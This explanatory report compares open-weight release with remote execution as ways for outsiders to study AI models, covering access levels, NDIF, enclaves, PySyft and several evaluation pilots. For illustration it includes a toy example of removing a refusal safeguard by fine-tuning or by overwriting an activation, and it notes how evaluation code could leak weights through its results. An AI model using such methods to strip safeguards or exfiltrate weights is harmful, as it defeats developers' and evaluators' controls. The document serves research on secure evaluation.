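# Open-weight release and remote execution of AI models: what each offers safety research, and what each risks

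## What are the two ways of opening a model to outsiders?

The developer of an AI model can let outsiders study it through open-weight release or remote execution. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone may download them and run a copy. In remote execution, the model stays on machines run by the developer or another host. A researcher sends the host a program, and the host runs it on the model and returns only the results.

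The outsiders are mostly university researchers, government institutes and non-profit testing groups. They want to know what dangerous things a model can do, how hard its refusals are to bypass, and what happens inside it when it produces an answer. How much they can learn depends a good deal on what the developer lets them access.

### Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning

A model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that combines them with an input to produce an output. A toy model with three weights is enough to illustrate these terms.

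Suppose the toy model only decides whether a chatbot should refuse a request. It checks whether the request is a how-to question and whether it mentions a weapon, recording 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies the first answer by a weight of 1 and the second by a weight of 2, adds the results, and multiplies the sum by a third weight, also 1, to get a refusal score. The chatbot refuses if the score is 2 or more. "How do I bake bread?" gives a sum and score of 1, so the chatbot answers. "How do I build a bomb?" gives a sum and score of 3, so it refuses.

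Running a model means doing this arithmetic for a given input. The sum in the middle is an activation, a value the model computes on the way to its output. A gradient measures how much the output changes relative to a small change in one of the numbers used to compute it. For the bomb question, raising either of the first two weights by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, while raising the third by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3 because that weight multiplies a sum of 3. The gradients are therefore 1, 1 and 3.

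Fine-tuning is further training that uses gradients to change the weights. Somebody who wants an answer to the bomb question can lower each weight by a tenth of its gradient, to 0.9, 1.9 and 0.7. The sum is now 2.8 and the score 1.96, just under the threshold, so the chatbot answers. This one small step removes the safeguard, and the chatbot still handles the bread question as before. Real models are more complicated, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models.

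Real models also need far more hardware than this toy. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that loading it at its original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory, on processors that cost about $300,000 at the time. They use the example to distinguish release from access, because anyone may download such a model but many researchers could not run it without renting machines.

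### The ladder of access

The usual terms for how much an outsider can see come from software testing. Casper and colleagues adapted them to AI and added the "de facto white-box" level, which matters most for remote execution.

| Level | What the outsider gets | In the toy model | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | "Refuse" or "answer" | Test questions, attacks by trial and error |
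| Grey-box | Some internal values as well | The score of 3, perhaps the sum | Attacks guided by the model's output probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any analysis of the internals, but no copy of the weights | Gradients, or a fine-tuning run on the host's machine | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Everything, including the weights | The numbers 1, 2 and 1 | Copying the model |

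A plain chat window or API gives the lowest of these levels of access, and open-weight release gives everyone the highest. Remote execution is meant to give de facto white-box access, though a host that permits only certain operations will leave the researcher with grey-box access. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, the top two levels differ only in whether the researcher can copy the parameters. If remote execution worked perfectly, a researcher would lose that ability but could still use every method of analysis. In 2024 they still considered designing interfaces that are comprehensive, flexible and secure an open research problem.

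Researchers want more than black-box access because black-box testing can reveal a failure by finding an input that triggers it, but no finite number of questions can show that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor may worry that a chatbot answers differently once users say they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to activations, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's declared politics from the model's internal values. If no such classifier succeeds, that is better evidence that the model will not pander on this point than any number of transcripts.

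The borders between the levels are not sharp. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, class much of the work on internal mechanisms as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues put it one level higher. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use three levels and count de facto white-box access as white-box. They also treat time and information as parts of access, with some reason, since they found that companies often still limited outside evaluators to black-box access and gave them days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

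A developer can also give white-box access without publishing the model. It can invite a few auditors to its offices to work on the full model there, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants. Open-weight release instead gives the top level of access to anyone, without screening.

### Why an ordinary API is not remote execution

Software that builds on a commercial model usually reaches it through an application programming interface (API), sending text to the company's servers and getting text back. Remote execution also keeps the weights with their owner, but it lets outsiders write the code that works directly with the model, whereas with an API the company writes that code.

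An API lets outsiders make only the kinds of request its host has chosen to support. Some APIs support many, which may include requests for the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or for fine-tuning. But a fine-tuning customer only uploads examples. The company's own code does the training, and the customer never sees a gradient. A user of the toy model's API could learn that the model refuses the bomb question, and could perhaps pay for a fine-tuned version, but could not get the gradient of the third weight unless the host offered it. Under remote execution, the researcher writes the few lines of code that compute that gradient, and the host runs them.

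In one proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, the host gives auditors complete access to a mock version of the model and its data. The auditors write and debug their tests on the mock, then submit the finished code to run on the real model and data. Stricter designs run the code in an enclave, an encrypted part of the machine that its operator cannot read. They also use attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software is running in the enclave.

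APIs and remote execution are both forms of structured access, meaning any arrangement that lets people use or study a model under rules the host can enforce.

### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

"Open-weight" and "open-source" have different meanings under the definition of open-source AI that the Open Source Initiative published in 2024, though journalists and companies often use the terms interchangeably. The Initiative also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under its AI definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold the data itself where the law or privacy requires it, as with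 medical records.

An open-weight release needs only the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define open models this way, and allow that a licence may restrict how people use them. Few well-known models meet the stricter standard. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* reports that when volunteers tested the definition, Pythia and OLMo, model families from non-profit laboratories, passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about data that the definition requires. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium, which released its model's weights, data and training code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, places Nvidia's Nemotron models in between, since Nvidia publishes much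 but not all of their training data. The definition may also change, and by November 2026 the initiative had begun holding public meetings, the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), to discuss its future.

The distinction matters because some research questions require the training data. Researchers cannot tell from the weights alone whether a model picked up a bias from its training text, or scored well on a test because that text included the questions. The ladder of access leaves out training data, and Casper and colleagues treat access to it separately, as "outside-the-box" access. A host could in principle let researchers run code on private training data as well as on a private model, so remote execution might offer more in this respect than a typical open-weight release.

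### Where the choice came from

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from the smallest of four versions to the largest, while it and its partners studied possible harms. In 2020, it kept the weights of the successor, GPT-3, private and sold access through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. The first was that sales would pay for its research. The second was that the models were so large that few organisations could have run them anyway. The third, and the only one about misuse, was that nobody could predict all the uses of such a model, so an API seemed safer than an open-source release, where access "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

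*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made a general case for the practice and gave it its name. Shevlane points out that a model is both information, because it is a file people can copy, and a tool, because it does things when run on the right computer. Developers who worried about misuse had mostly focused on which information to withhold. Shevlane thought this was a poor way to prevent misuse, because no amount of know-how lets the recipient do only good. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that often produced offensive text. Its makers published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could do anything with it. Information also spreads from one recipient to the next, and the person who shared it cannot take it back.

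In a shorter version, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this last point to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can avoid this by watching how people use the model and narrowing or withdrawing access when harm appears.

That alone would only let researchers enter text and read the model's output. Shevlane therefore proposed a basic form of remote execution, in which a researcher uploads a tool that automates an analysis of the model's internals, and the developer runs it and sends back the results. He compared this to the remote analysis of health records and said that OpenMined, a community of privacy researchers, was already working on the infrastructure.

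Shevlane also considers the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. The second point seems right, but it does little to answer the objection by itself because, as Shevlane concedes, structured access leaves the decisions with the developer until some wider system of governance takes them over.

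*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted (a web page where people can try the model), API, downloadable, and fully open with data and code. Solaiman objects to treating release as a choice between open and closed. As release becomes more open, audits and outside research become easier, but risks become harder to control. The gradient orders releases by how much control the developer gives up, while the ladder of access orders them by how much the researcher can see. Remote execution is attractive because it would be near the top of the ladder but only around the middle of the gradient, close to an API.

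A model can become more open over time, but its developer cannot close it again once the weights are out. GPT-2 began as a staged release and is now a free download. The image generator Stable Diffusion was available only through its developer's servers for twelve days in 2022 before its weights leaked. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can stop new downloads but cannot revoke the copies that people already have, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models, makes the same point about current releases. A developer in doubt thus has a reason to start closed and open up later, though not a decisive one, since outsiders can find fewer of the model's faults while they wait. Researchers may also value the permanence that worries the developer, because nobody can take a downloaded model away from them halfway through a study, whereas companies regularly retire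 the models they host.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

Researchers who work only with downloaded models can choose among many strong ones, but the strongest models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a general index of capability on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed model, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. Most of the other capable open-weight models, including GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen, are also Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). Open-weight models made up more than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the market in 2025, according to OECD figures in *Balancing innovation, transparency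 and risk in open-weight models*.

Three things matter in comparing the two routes. The first is what researchers can learn and prove, meaning which questions outsiders can answer about a model and how far other people can check the answers. The second is misuse, meaning the harm people could do with the access beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. The third is developer control, meaning what the developer can still observe, limit or withdraw once outsiders have access.

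## How can a researcher run code on a model without receiving it?

Northeastern University runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets researchers read and alter the internal values of large language models without downloading them. It suits researchers who trust the host with their experiments. Testing a company's private model with secret questions is harder, because the company must not see the questions and the tester must not get the weights. For such cases, engineers have combined encrypted hardware with a procedure for agreeing on what code may run.

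### Sending the experiment to the model

In most studies of a model's internals, the researcher inserts code between two steps of the model's computation to read or change the values there. Normally the researcher needs the model and the code on the same machine. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate them. The NNsight software packs the researcher's code into a small file, and NDIF runs it on a model that it has already loaded onto its own processors.

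The packed experiment is called an intervention graph. Any model's computation can be drawn as a graph in which operations take in values and produce new ones. The researcher's code is a second, smaller graph, connected to the model's by getters, which carry values from the model into the code, and setters, which carry values from the code back into the model. In the toy model that refuses the bomb question, a getter could read the sum of 3 and a setter could replace it with 1. The model would then multiply 1 by its third weight, get a refusal score of 1, and answer the question, with its weights unchanged. The combined graph cannot contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use a value the model computes only at layer 10 to set a value at layer 5.

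Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The researcher loads an outline of the model, which has the names and sizes of its layers but no weights. They then write a few lines of code against this outline. The code gives the model the prompt "The truth is the", sets three of the values inside layer 16 to 10, and saves the output. A researcher who also wants to see layer 16's original values adds a line that copies and saves them first.

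The instructions don't run while the researcher writes them, so the method is called deferred execution. NNsight records the instructions as a graph, converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. One setting determines whether the experiment runs on NDIF or on the researcher's own machine, so researchers can develop a method on a small model locally and then run the same code on a large one.

At NDIF, a router passes the request to the processors that hold the right model. The largest models do not fit on one processor, so each processor holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph. The model computes its early layers normally. At layer 16 the three values change, and the remaining layers use the changed values. NDIF stores the output and anything else the code marked for saving, and the researcher's machine fetches them. In this example, the model produces "lie" where it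 would have produced "truth". The researcher has found three values that can reverse the meaning of the model's output, without receiving any of its weights.

Newer versions of NNsight extract the researcher's code and run it alongside the model instead of recording a graph. When the code reaches a line that uses a layer's value, it pauses until the model has computed that value. The code therefore works with actual numbers and can include ordinary conditions, such as changing layer 10 only if a value at layer 5 is above some threshold. It has to read layers in the order the model runs them. If it tried to read layer 1 after layer 5, it would be waiting for a value the model had already produced. One drawback is that the host now runs general Python code, which is harder to check than a graph of known operations. The technical guide to NNsight includes a whitelist of Python modules for remote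 runs.

Because an experiment alters only its own run, many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model. Earlier systems made this harder. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model, which made sharing the model unsafe, so each user needed a separate copy. Petals, a network of volunteers' machines, runs the researcher's steps on the researcher's own computer, so the model's intermediate values must be sent there over the internet and back at every intervention.

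### What NDIF's users take on trust

NDIF hosts open-weight models to spare researchers the cost and engineering of running them. The weights are already public, so NDIF does not have to keep them secret. Researchers needed this help when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on model internals. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a standard test of knowledge, although anyone could download much stronger ones. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or collaborator, and runs on a computing cluster at the University of Illinois.

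Users have to trust NDIF as the host. It can read their prompts and code, and they get no proof that it ran the model they named or left their code unaltered. This risk is mild with public models, because a researcher who doubts a result can rent machines and repeat the experiment on a downloaded copy. Researchers would not be able to check results from a closed model this way.

*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) presents open models as only the first stage. Bau, one of NDIF's developers, hopes companies will later offer closed models through the same interface, on neutral hosts that limit how much data may leave. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider this technically feasible, but they name the lack of access to closed models as a key limitation of their system. NDIF still describes itself as a host of open models.

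### How an enclave keeps its operator out

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) starts from two ways the operator of a computer can cheat its users. The operator can read their data, or run a different program from the one they asked for and send back false results. Chip makers have designed enclaves to prevent both.

The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. The chip derives from them a private key, which it can use to sign messages, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so an outsider can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip and not from software imitating one.

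To stop the operator from reading data, the chip creates a separate key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An operator who took out the memory or the disk would find only encrypted data, since the keys are in hardware that no software can read.

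Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection must cover them too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes one design in which the enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them in its own private memory. It also switches off the debugging and performance-measuring functions that somebody could use to spy on the computation.

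This encryption is useless if the software inside the enclave leaks data. If the enclave's operating system accepted remote logins, an administrator could log in and change the program. The software therefore must not support remote login, a keyboard or a screen, and it must have few or no ways to send messages out. Outsiders also need proof that the enclave is actually running this software.

The first part of the proof is a measurement of the enclave's software. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next one before handing control to it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. The chip signs a report of these hashes, which is called the attestation.

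A hash alone shows that some fixed program is running, but not which one. Developers of enclave software therefore aim for reproducible builds. They publish the source code and ensure that turning it into a runnable program always produces exactly the same file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare hashes. One honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substituted program, and users who lack the time or skill can leave the rebuilding to someone they trust.

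Each user checks the attestation before sending any data:

- The signature must lead back to the chip maker's certificate.
- The report must include a random number that the user has just supplied, which stops the operator from replaying an old report from an honest run.
- Every hash must match the one the user expects.

The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started, and the user's encrypted connection depends on that key. Otherwise, an operator could show a valid report from one machine while sending the data to another.

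If any hash is wrong, the user sends nothing. A developer can automate this check for the weights. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the encrypted weights sit in ordinary cloud storage and a separate server holds the key. The enclave sends its attestation to the server, which checks it, encrypts the key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends the encrypted key back.

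### What the parties still have to trust

The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting. If the secrets burned into the chips leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, a forger can produce convincing attestations. The lowest layers of software, such as the processor's firmware, are closed-source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that this risk is limited, because the firmware is the same for every customer and an operator cannot use it to target one victim. The attestation also reflects the firmware's version, so users can refuse old versions. These are good defences against a dishonest operator, but they would not help against an undiscovered flaw in the current version.

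Users must also trust the cloud operator and the chip maker not to collude, since together they could defeat the scheme, though either would have trouble cheating alone. In theory, users could avoid trusting a chip at all by using homomorphic encryption, which computes on data that stays encrypted throughout. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that this technique was not yet mature enough for models of this size.

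The remaining risks come from how people build and configure each system. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to summarise private messages with AI. It found several vulnerabilities that undermined the promised privacy, and Meta then fixed them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any input the system fails to measure or validate can become a weakness. The key server is another weak point. If it belongs to an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over the administrator's login can change who may have the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running the server on the developer's own machine or inside the enclave, though both are harder to engineer.

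### Why an enclave does not protect two users from each other

The enclave described so far protects its users from the operator. In a safety evaluation, the two users, the developer and the evaluator, also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this need with the millionaires' problem, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances.

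Two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their balances can simply use an enclave. One of them starts it with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, reports whose is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both check the attestation and then send in their balances. The operator sees nothing, and each millionaire learns only who is richer.

The millionaires' choice of program protects them from each other. If they had approved one that printed both balances, the enclave would have run it just as securely. Even the program they chose would leak if one of them could run it repeatedly with made-up balances. A cheat could halve the range of possible balances with each run and so find any balance under a billion dollars, to the dollar, in thirty runs. The two therefore have to agree on both what the program does and how often it may run.

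They can agree because both can read the whole program. But a developer and an evaluator often cannot show each other their code, so each would have to approve a program that it is not allowed to read. The code that runs a model reveals its architecture, which companies guard almost as closely as the weights, and the evaluator's code may reveal what the evaluator is testing for.

### Agreeing on code that neither side can fully see

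PySyft, an open-source program from OpenMined, organises this agreement. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small 2024 trial of it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Each organisation set up a server with its confidential asset (a model or a set of test questions) and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. As in the proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, a researcher at either organisation could write an evaluation using the mocks and submit the code. Staff at both organisations read the code and signed their approval before the enclave ran it on the real assets. Only the researcher who started the evaluation received the results.

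The researcher also attaches policies to the code that set what it may use, what it may return and under what conditions it may run. An example in OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* lets a function use one named dataset and run only once, which would stop the cheating millionaire. There are only a few ready-made policies, and OpenMined expects people to review the code as well. That review matters because, according to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft up to version 0.9.5 ran approved code without automatic checks or proper isolation, so one careless approval could expose the whole server.

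In the 2024 trial, the researcher could see the model's entire architecture. This did no harm because GPT-2 was standing in for Anthropic's private models, but no company would accept it for a model it wanted to protect. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side hide parts of its code. Any program is built from smaller functions, down to basic operations like adding two lists of numbers. The trade secret is which of these operations the program uses and in what order. A developer may hide the lines that reveal this as long as they call only functions on an allow-list, all of which compute locally and cannot send data anywhere. A library called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines against the list, and the other side receives an attestation that they passed.

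For the toy model, an evaluator could learn from this that the hidden lines only multiply, add and compare. The evaluator would not learn the weights or how the model combines them, but would know that those lines could not send the test questions to the developer.

The method protects the evaluator's questions better than it protects the weights. If only the evaluator receives the results, the developer's hidden code cannot leak the questions. But the evaluator's hidden code produces the results, which leave the enclave. Trask and colleagues require the allow-list for that code to exclude functions that would leak the developer's secrets. Even so, if the code can reach the model's internals, it can use simple arithmetic to copy a few weights into what looks like a table of scores. The developer therefore also needs some control over what the results contain.

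### One double-blind evaluation from launch to shutdown

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). One evaluator, the non-profit AI auditing institute AVERI, used unpublished questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. Trask and colleagues describe the general procedure in seven steps.

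1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the test questions and the code that asks and scores them.
2. One side launches the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other privilege over it.
3. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock for the other to work with. They can skip this when the model accepts prompts in a standard format.
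5. Both sides upload their real assets and code through encrypted connections, blacking out whatever they need to hide.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code, checks the attestation that the hidden lines call only allowed functions, and approves or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on. It then shuts down, and the chip destroys the key to its memory.

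In the evaluation with AVERI, the enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. The questions covered subjects from chemical weapons to self-harm and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI encrypted the questions and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff judged. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

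Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot fell short of the full design. Gemini depends on proprietary components, and rebuilding it from open-source ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or have it checked against an allow-list, but agreed to go ahead anyway. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the exact builds because doing so requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

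These gaps matter more together than separately. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave, so an evaluator had to take its word at several points where the design calls for independent proof. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets at stake, but weaker evidence that the procedure would stop a developer determined to see the questions.

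Even a flawless run would not prove that the company's customers use the tested model. An attestation covers only what is inside the enclave, and a company could submit a more cautious version for testing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a protocol to address this problem. An enclave loads the model, the audit code and the test data, runs the test, and publishes the signed result in a public registry, where users can check whether the system they are using has passed.

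### Adding a view of the model's internals

AVERI's evaluation kept its questions secret, but AVERI had only black-box access, meaning it could send prompts and read answers. NDIF gives much deeper access, but only to models that are already public. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a design that would combine the two approaches. It calls this a "glass-box" evaluation because the evaluator can look inside the model but cannot take it away.

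The design places three components around the model. An enclave keeps the weights and the test hidden, as in the Gemini pilot. A standard set of commands, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, lets the evaluator request signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. All results pass through a "governed egress pipeline", which limits how much information about the model can leave. The pipeline is meant to address a problem that allow-lists leave open, that the evaluator's results could carry the weights out. The design offers three deployment options, which distribute trust differently so that more developers might agree to take part.

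The enclave hardware exists, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes it as ready for production use. The instrumentation layer had been designed but not yet built or tested when the paper was written, and the paper recommends starting with a small pilot facility.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has since built part of a similar system. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, inside GPU enclaves with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute for studying model internals. It also demonstrated software to control what an evaluator may access. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves, describes the work.

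Vllm-lens attaches small pieces of code, called hooks, that copy a model's activations as each layer runs. Software commonly speeds up models by recording the GPU's instructions once and replaying them for each new word. The hooks do not run during a replay, so vllm-lens turns the recording off, which makes the model run more slowly.

Pour Demain's architecture lets evaluators record a model's activations and steer the model by altering them, much as in the Llama example. Evaluators can also see which of the model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, handle each piece of text, and can compute gradients for the input. Fine-tuning is not among the listed capabilities, so an evaluator could not test how easily further training removes the model's refusals, and would have somewhat less than de facto white-box access.

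The demonstration shows that tools for studying a very large model's internals can work inside an enclave. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so no developer had to decide whether the protection was good enough for weights it wanted to keep secret.

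## What have trials of remote execution shown?

Researchers already use NDIF for ordinary work on public models. Where the model or the data is private, remote execution has been tried in only a handful of small trials between 2023 and 2026, most of them using OpenMined's software. Organisations with confidential models or data have managed to agree on a test and run it. In the one trial that timed both steps, reaching agreement took far longer than running the test. No outsider studied the internals of a company's private model in any of these trials.

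### Trials on private data

One of the earliest trials involved a recommendation algorithm, not a language model. The Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, worked on it in 2023 with OpenMined and the French video site Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Dailymotion put private records of its algorithm's recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers invented records to practise on. The researchers wrote code to check whether the algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the code and let it run on the real records, and the researchers found no disproportionate promotion of such videos.

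Because the researchers never saw the data, both sides avoided an extensive legal review. But the researchers could use only the records Dailymotion already held, and could not feed the algorithm their own inputs, which a safety evaluator needs to do with a chatbot.

*third party evals*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes another trial with OpenMined, in which an evaluator searched a model's training data for documents about certain biological agents. The search ranked documents by how often they used telltale words, giving more weight to words that were rare elsewhere. It found most of the documents it was meant to find. EleutherAI did not test more advanced search methods because it mainly wanted to try out the procedure for third-party evaluation. The trial let an outsider search training data, which most open-weight releases do not allow.

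### The 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute

The small 2024 trial of PySyft was, as far as its organisers knew, the first practical test of Nvidia's H100 enclaves for an AI evaluation between two organisations. It used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential data. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia provided the services that checked its attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the institute had to vouch for the machine.

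Trask and colleagues write that they ran the pilot to learn whether two organisations could jointly approve a computation and how much of people's time this would take, not to test the enclave's security. With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Participants spent 1 minute and 11 seconds of that waiting for the model and questions to reach the enclave, the computation to run and the results to come back. They spent the other 96% of the time working on the evaluation themselves.

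Beers and Toner write that running the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and the questions were in the enclave, whereas the organisers report 71 seconds. The two figures do not strictly conflict, but "under two hours" would be an unusual way to describe 71 seconds. Beers and Toner cite the organisers' account as their source and do not explain the longer time, which may include some of the set-up or come from another run. The organisers' figure is the better one to use because it is more precise and comes from the people who ran the pilot.

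Even so, the 28-minute figure is a poor guide to how long a real evaluation would take. Putting five questions to a small model takes hardly any computing, whereas just sending the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B over a fast connection of ten gigabits per second would take about eleven minutes. Reviewers with real secrets to protect would also read the code more slowly. The figure leaves out the time spent setting up servers, opening firewalls and getting permission within each organisation. The organisers had planned to assess how long permission took but published no result.

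Participants said the process had shown them too much technical detail. They asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

Beers and Toner concluded that companies could no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside researchers. They thought the foundational research was done and only engineering remained. The pilot was too weak to support these conclusions. It protected nothing secret, Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's whole architecture. The organisers also listed open research problems, including how to stop information leaking when many GPUs work together. OpenMined has since acknowledged that the pilot did not reach the central milestone of two organisations protecting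 their actual confidential assets. Beers and Toner were also not entirely disinterested, since OpenMined names their research centre at Georgetown University among the early funders and supporters of PySyft.

### The 2026 Gemini evaluation

Google DeepMind's pilot with AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute involved real secrets. Its main purpose was to keep test questions out of training data. Trask and colleagues' paper on the pilot cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models they examined.

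Evaluators have usually relied on contracts and companies' promises not to log the evaluators' questions. But an ordinary API gives the company every question in readable form, so the questions could accidentally end up in a later training run. An evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but according to the paper, no outside evaluator is known to have received an unprotected copy of a frontier model for this purpose.

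Both evaluators had only black-box access, and Google DeepMind saw neither their prompts nor the answers. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model built for speed and low cost. It ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of the memory that Llama 3.1 405B needs.

The pilot's published results lack detail. Isaac and colleagues, who announced it, refer readers to the technical paper for the findings, but the paper gives no scores, number of prompts or running time. Readers therefore cannot tell how often Gemini gave harmful answers about chemical weapons or self-harm. They also cannot check whether it scored much better on older questions than on the secret ones, which would suggest that it had seen the older questions in training. The paper puts the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, but takes this figure from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not from measurements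 of Gemini.

Trask and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is now the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code, rather than the speed of the hardware. They cite the 2024 pilot for this and do not say how many hours the Gemini pilot took. The claim is still plausible, since human work was already the main bottleneck in 2024, when nothing secret was involved. OpenMined's acknowledgements mention Google's security, legal and engineering staff, which suggests a much larger effort than one half-hour call.

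Part of that effort was engineering, although Google DeepMind did not go as far as rebuilding Gemini from open-source components. A second evaluation of the same model should take less effort, because the parties could reuse much of the software and perhaps the agreements. The pilot included two evaluations, but the paper does not compare the effort each took. All its authors belong to the five organisations that took part, so it is not an independent assessment.

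### What it costs to look inside a model

The best measurements of computing overhead come from Pour Demain, which ran GLM-5.1 on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed ordinary use of the model by 6.7%. When Pour Demain attached vllm-lens, the tool for recording activations, the slowdown caused by the enclave rose to 33.4%.

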